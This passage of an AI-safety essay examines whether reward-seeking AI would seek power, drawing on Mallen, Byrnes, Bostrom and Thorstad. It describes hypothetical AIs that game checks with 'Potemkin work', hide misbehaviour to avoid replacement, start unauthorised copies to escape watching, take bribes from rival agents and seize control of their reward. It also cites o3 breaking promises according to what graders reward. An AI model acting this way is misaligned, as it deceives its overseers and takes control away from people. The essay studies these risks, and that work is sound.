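Fitness-seekers are often easy to satisfy. A developer can record a high score using very few resources, so an AI that wants high scores could have nearly everything it wants while people stay in control. Mallen calls an AI "satisfied" if it wouldn't take any substantial risk of losing what it has to get more. This protects people only while rebellion is risky, because an AI that was certain of winning could be satisfied in this sense and still take over.

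Copies of a fitness-seeker also generally don't share a goal. If every copy of a schemer wants the same paperclips, they have reason to work together. A reward-seeking copy cares only about the reward for its current episode, and would report another copy if this earned it more reward. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward. An AI that gets its reward after a short piece of work has little time to seize power. If it regards its whole deployment as one episode, taking over becomes a more plausible way to get a high reward. Copies could also share a goal if each one wanted reward for every model with the same weights. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* calls this "beyond-episode reward-seeking".

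An AI that cared only about the reward for a single action would be even more isolated, because hardly any single action could give it control. Mallen finds this only slightly reassuring, because once the AI controlled the reward system, it could reward the earlier actions that had helped it gain control, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

His third reason is that people will probably notice fitness-seekers early. A schemer can wait years for its chance, but a reward-seeker has only the current episode to get its reward, and may not care if someone catches it afterwards. Mallen expects it to make crude attempts to raise its score long before it is dangerous. He doubts that developers would always stop when they saw this.

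These reasons apply least to an AI that wants to be the one doing the work in deployment. It would hide bad behaviour to avoid replacement, and satisfying it could mean giving it important work. Being in use is a state of the world, so this goal is distal. Mallen ranks aims as more dangerous the further they lie beyond the immediate reward, which gives the safety argument some support. But his reasons concern how long a goal lasts, how much it takes to satisfy and which copies of the agent share it, and a goal about inputs could also be long-lasting, hard to satisfy and shared by all copies.

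### Four routes to catastrophe

Mallen still thinks fitness-seekers could lead to people losing control, and he describes four ways this could happen. He acknowledges that the analysis is speculative.

He calls one of them "Potemkin work", after the fake villages. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only where someone might check. Safety research is hard to check, whereas a developer can test whether a new model scores better on a benchmark. AI labour could therefore speed up the development of powerful systems while producing safety work that only looks good. An AI can do this kind of harm without seeking power, so even if step 4 is true, it doesn't protect against this harm.

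Another danger is that the goal will not last. An AI that learned to seek reward in training may find no reward to seek in deployment, and when it reflects on what to do instead, it could adopt almost any goal. If one copy adopts an ambitious goal, it can spread that goal to other copies through shared memory or messages. Mallen expects long-term goals to prevail over short-term ones, because an AI that wants only its current reward has little interest in what later copies will want. Satisfying an AI's desire for near-term success could make this worse, because once it has all it can get, a slight interest in the distant future may begin to determine what it does.

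Being easy to satisfy also makes a fitness-seeker easy to bribe, so it could serve someone else's ambition even if it had little of its own. A rival AI, or a person trying to take power, could promise it a high reward for its help, and the promise would be believable because it would be so easy to keep. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such an AI to a hungry dog, which works hard for its trainer's food but loses interest if it finds some spilled nearby. A well-fed dog is harder to tempt, but food also motivates it less.

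Mallen's last route, "outcome enforcement", is the only one in which the AI takes control to secure what it already wanted. He shares some of the scepticism about whether wanting reward on one episode would motivate an AI to take over the world. But people are unpredictable, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find force more reliable than their goodwill, even if it wants little. This agrees with the calculation above, in which even the agent that counts only 10 steps makes its attempt once it is more than 95 percent sure of success.

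Mallen also describes how an AI could come to seek power gradually. It might start an unauthorised copy of itself just to explore without anyone watching. It would then have a reason to keep people from finding out while they could still correct it. His main reservation is that by the time an AI is capable of taking over, it may no longer be a fitness-seeker.

### A button that the AI wants someone to press

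In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes (2025) examines an AI whose developers deliberately give it a goal close to its reward. They connect the reward function to a physical button on a wall and turn off the AI's other drives. Once the AI understands the world fairly well, they press the button a few times while it watches on video. Byrnes expects it to crave further presses, much as a person craves an addictive drug after trying it. The developers can then offer to press the button in return for work. In his example, the AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 billion, and the owner waits a year to check that it broke no laws before pressing the button.

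Byrnes thinks this could produce a lot of useful work as long as the AI can't seize the button or manipulate its owner. Once it can do either, he calls it "a terrible plan". An AI that gained control might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to do it. It might also build more buttons. He can't say which, because the AI would be choosing among situations unlike any it had experienced. But he thinks it would probably want to wipe out most or all people, if it could, because they might interfere with the button.

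In the comments on *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes denies that a desire for button presses counts as wireheading. The AI wants something to happen in the room, so its goal is distal, although that event comes just before the reward. The example shows that a small, easily granted wish can become dangerous when the AI's owner can no longer refuse it. It doesn't show what an ungrounded agent would do, because the AI has to recognise a button and a person's hand, which takes a fair amount of grounding.

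The post also quotes a proposal by Bostrom for making such a wish safer. *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI that values secret strings of numbers, which its operator hands out one at a time. The first string is worth 99 percent of all the utility the AI could ever have, the second is worth 99 percent of what remains, and so on. Suppose that rebelling carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the first string and, with it, all later ones, while cooperating carries less than a 1 percent risk. A cooperating AI then expects more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of its maximum utility from the first string alone. Rebelling yields an expected 0.98 at most, even if success would secure every later string, so the AI cooperates.

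Bostrom worried that the AI would not trust its operator, who might change his mind, raise the standard or fall ill. If those risks came to 3 percent, cooperation would be worth at most 0.97. Rebellion with a 2 percent risk would be worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the AI would rebel. An AI that is almost fully satisfied and has little interest in the future has much less to gain from power. But its choice still depends on how reliable it thinks the operator is compared with itself, and a more capable AI will judge that differently.

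### What the theorems about power leave open

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for expecting AI to seize power is weaker than its supporters think. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

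He mainly criticizes a set of theorems that Alex Turner, who later argued that reward is not the optimization target, published with colleagues in 2021. The theorems show that under most reward functions it is best to keep one's options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. Here "most" means most of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the possible outcomes. In a simplified case, shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on gives a choice of two others, and the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Getting the best outcome requires staying on in four of the six possible orders and shutting down in the other two.

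Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is very different from conquering the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but only if those agents hardly discount the future, so the conjecture doesn't cover a reward-seeker with a short horizon. Thorstad also points out that an agent pursues the goal it has, not a shuffled version of it. The number of other possible goals matters only if training could easily have produced them.

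He illustrates the problem with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If designers replace the single shutdown state with a big enough Dreamland, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents really would go, designers have an easy fix for power-seeking. But a sophisticated agent might see that all those states are much alike, in which case counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour from the start. Dreamland resembles the delusion box, except that an agent in the box may have to worry about people who could switch it off.

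These objections are strong against arguments that apply to goals in general. Someone who argues that an input-directed agent will seek power because most agents do has no good answer to Thorstad. The objections have less force against the arguments of Ring and Orseau or Cohen, which begin by specifying what the agent values, because one can then calculate what that agent would gain from protection without using the theorems.

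A purely input-directed agent would have no scruples about taking resources from people, since its goal gives no weight to anyone's welfare. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) discusses an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. If a region's state can affect the agent's utility by at most *c*, the agent will strip that region whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses and lets the agent gain more than *c* elsewhere. For an agent that cares only about its readings, *c* is 0 for any region that doesn't affect them. Thorstad accepts that an agent indifferent to people would treat them badly, and compares this to how he treats coffee beans. He objects to the assumption that designers would build such an agent, when they could give it more concern for people, limit its utility or make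 it averse to risk. Those remedies may work, but giving the agent an input-directed goal doesn't provide any of them.

Thorstad also argues that modern language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. That refusal is weak evidence about a reward-seeker, because the late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiment kept or broke its promises largely according to what it believed the grader would reward.

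### Safe because of what it cannot do

An agent that wants to protect a forged reading has to know that its computer needs electricity and that certain people could cut the power. An agent too poorly grounded to have a goal about warm air may well be unable to know these things.

If competent planning does require grounding, an ungrounded agent could not secure a power supply or work out how to use the brick, and people would have little to fear from its plans. But it would be safe because it could not plan competently, so it would be just as safe if its goal were to rule the world.

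If competent planning does not require grounding, an ungrounded agent could be as capable as a grounded one. Its internal states might track the power supply and the operators' habits closely enough to guide its actions, even if philosophers would deny that those states refer to anything. With a long horizon, it would have as much reason as a grounded agent to protect its inputs. The fact that its goal is about inputs does not keep people safe in either case.

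If an agent is safe only because it lacks the ability to seek power, that safety ends once it gains the ability. The reactor agent that wanted lines of text reading "300 degrees" did better once it had an internal quantity that matched the reactor's real temperature. If operators sometimes switched it off, it would also do better with one that matched their working hours. Developers encourage this kind of learning because it makes an agent better at its job. Thorstad complains that theorists imagine a "wise fool", an agent wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to see what is wrong with doing so. Defenders of the safety argument have the opposite problem, because they need an agent that is clever enough to be worth building but can't work out that it needs electricity to keep running. Even a weak agent might not stay harmless if a stronger one did the planning and gave it reward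 in exchange for help.

If an agent is safe because of what its goal is, it would stay safe as it became more capable. One way to check this is to imagine giving the agent an accurate model of the world, without changing its goal, and ask what it would do. An agent that cares only about its reading during the next minute would still have no use for a power station, while one that cares about its readings for the next century might want several. The time horizon makes the same difference for agents that care about the air in the greenhouse.
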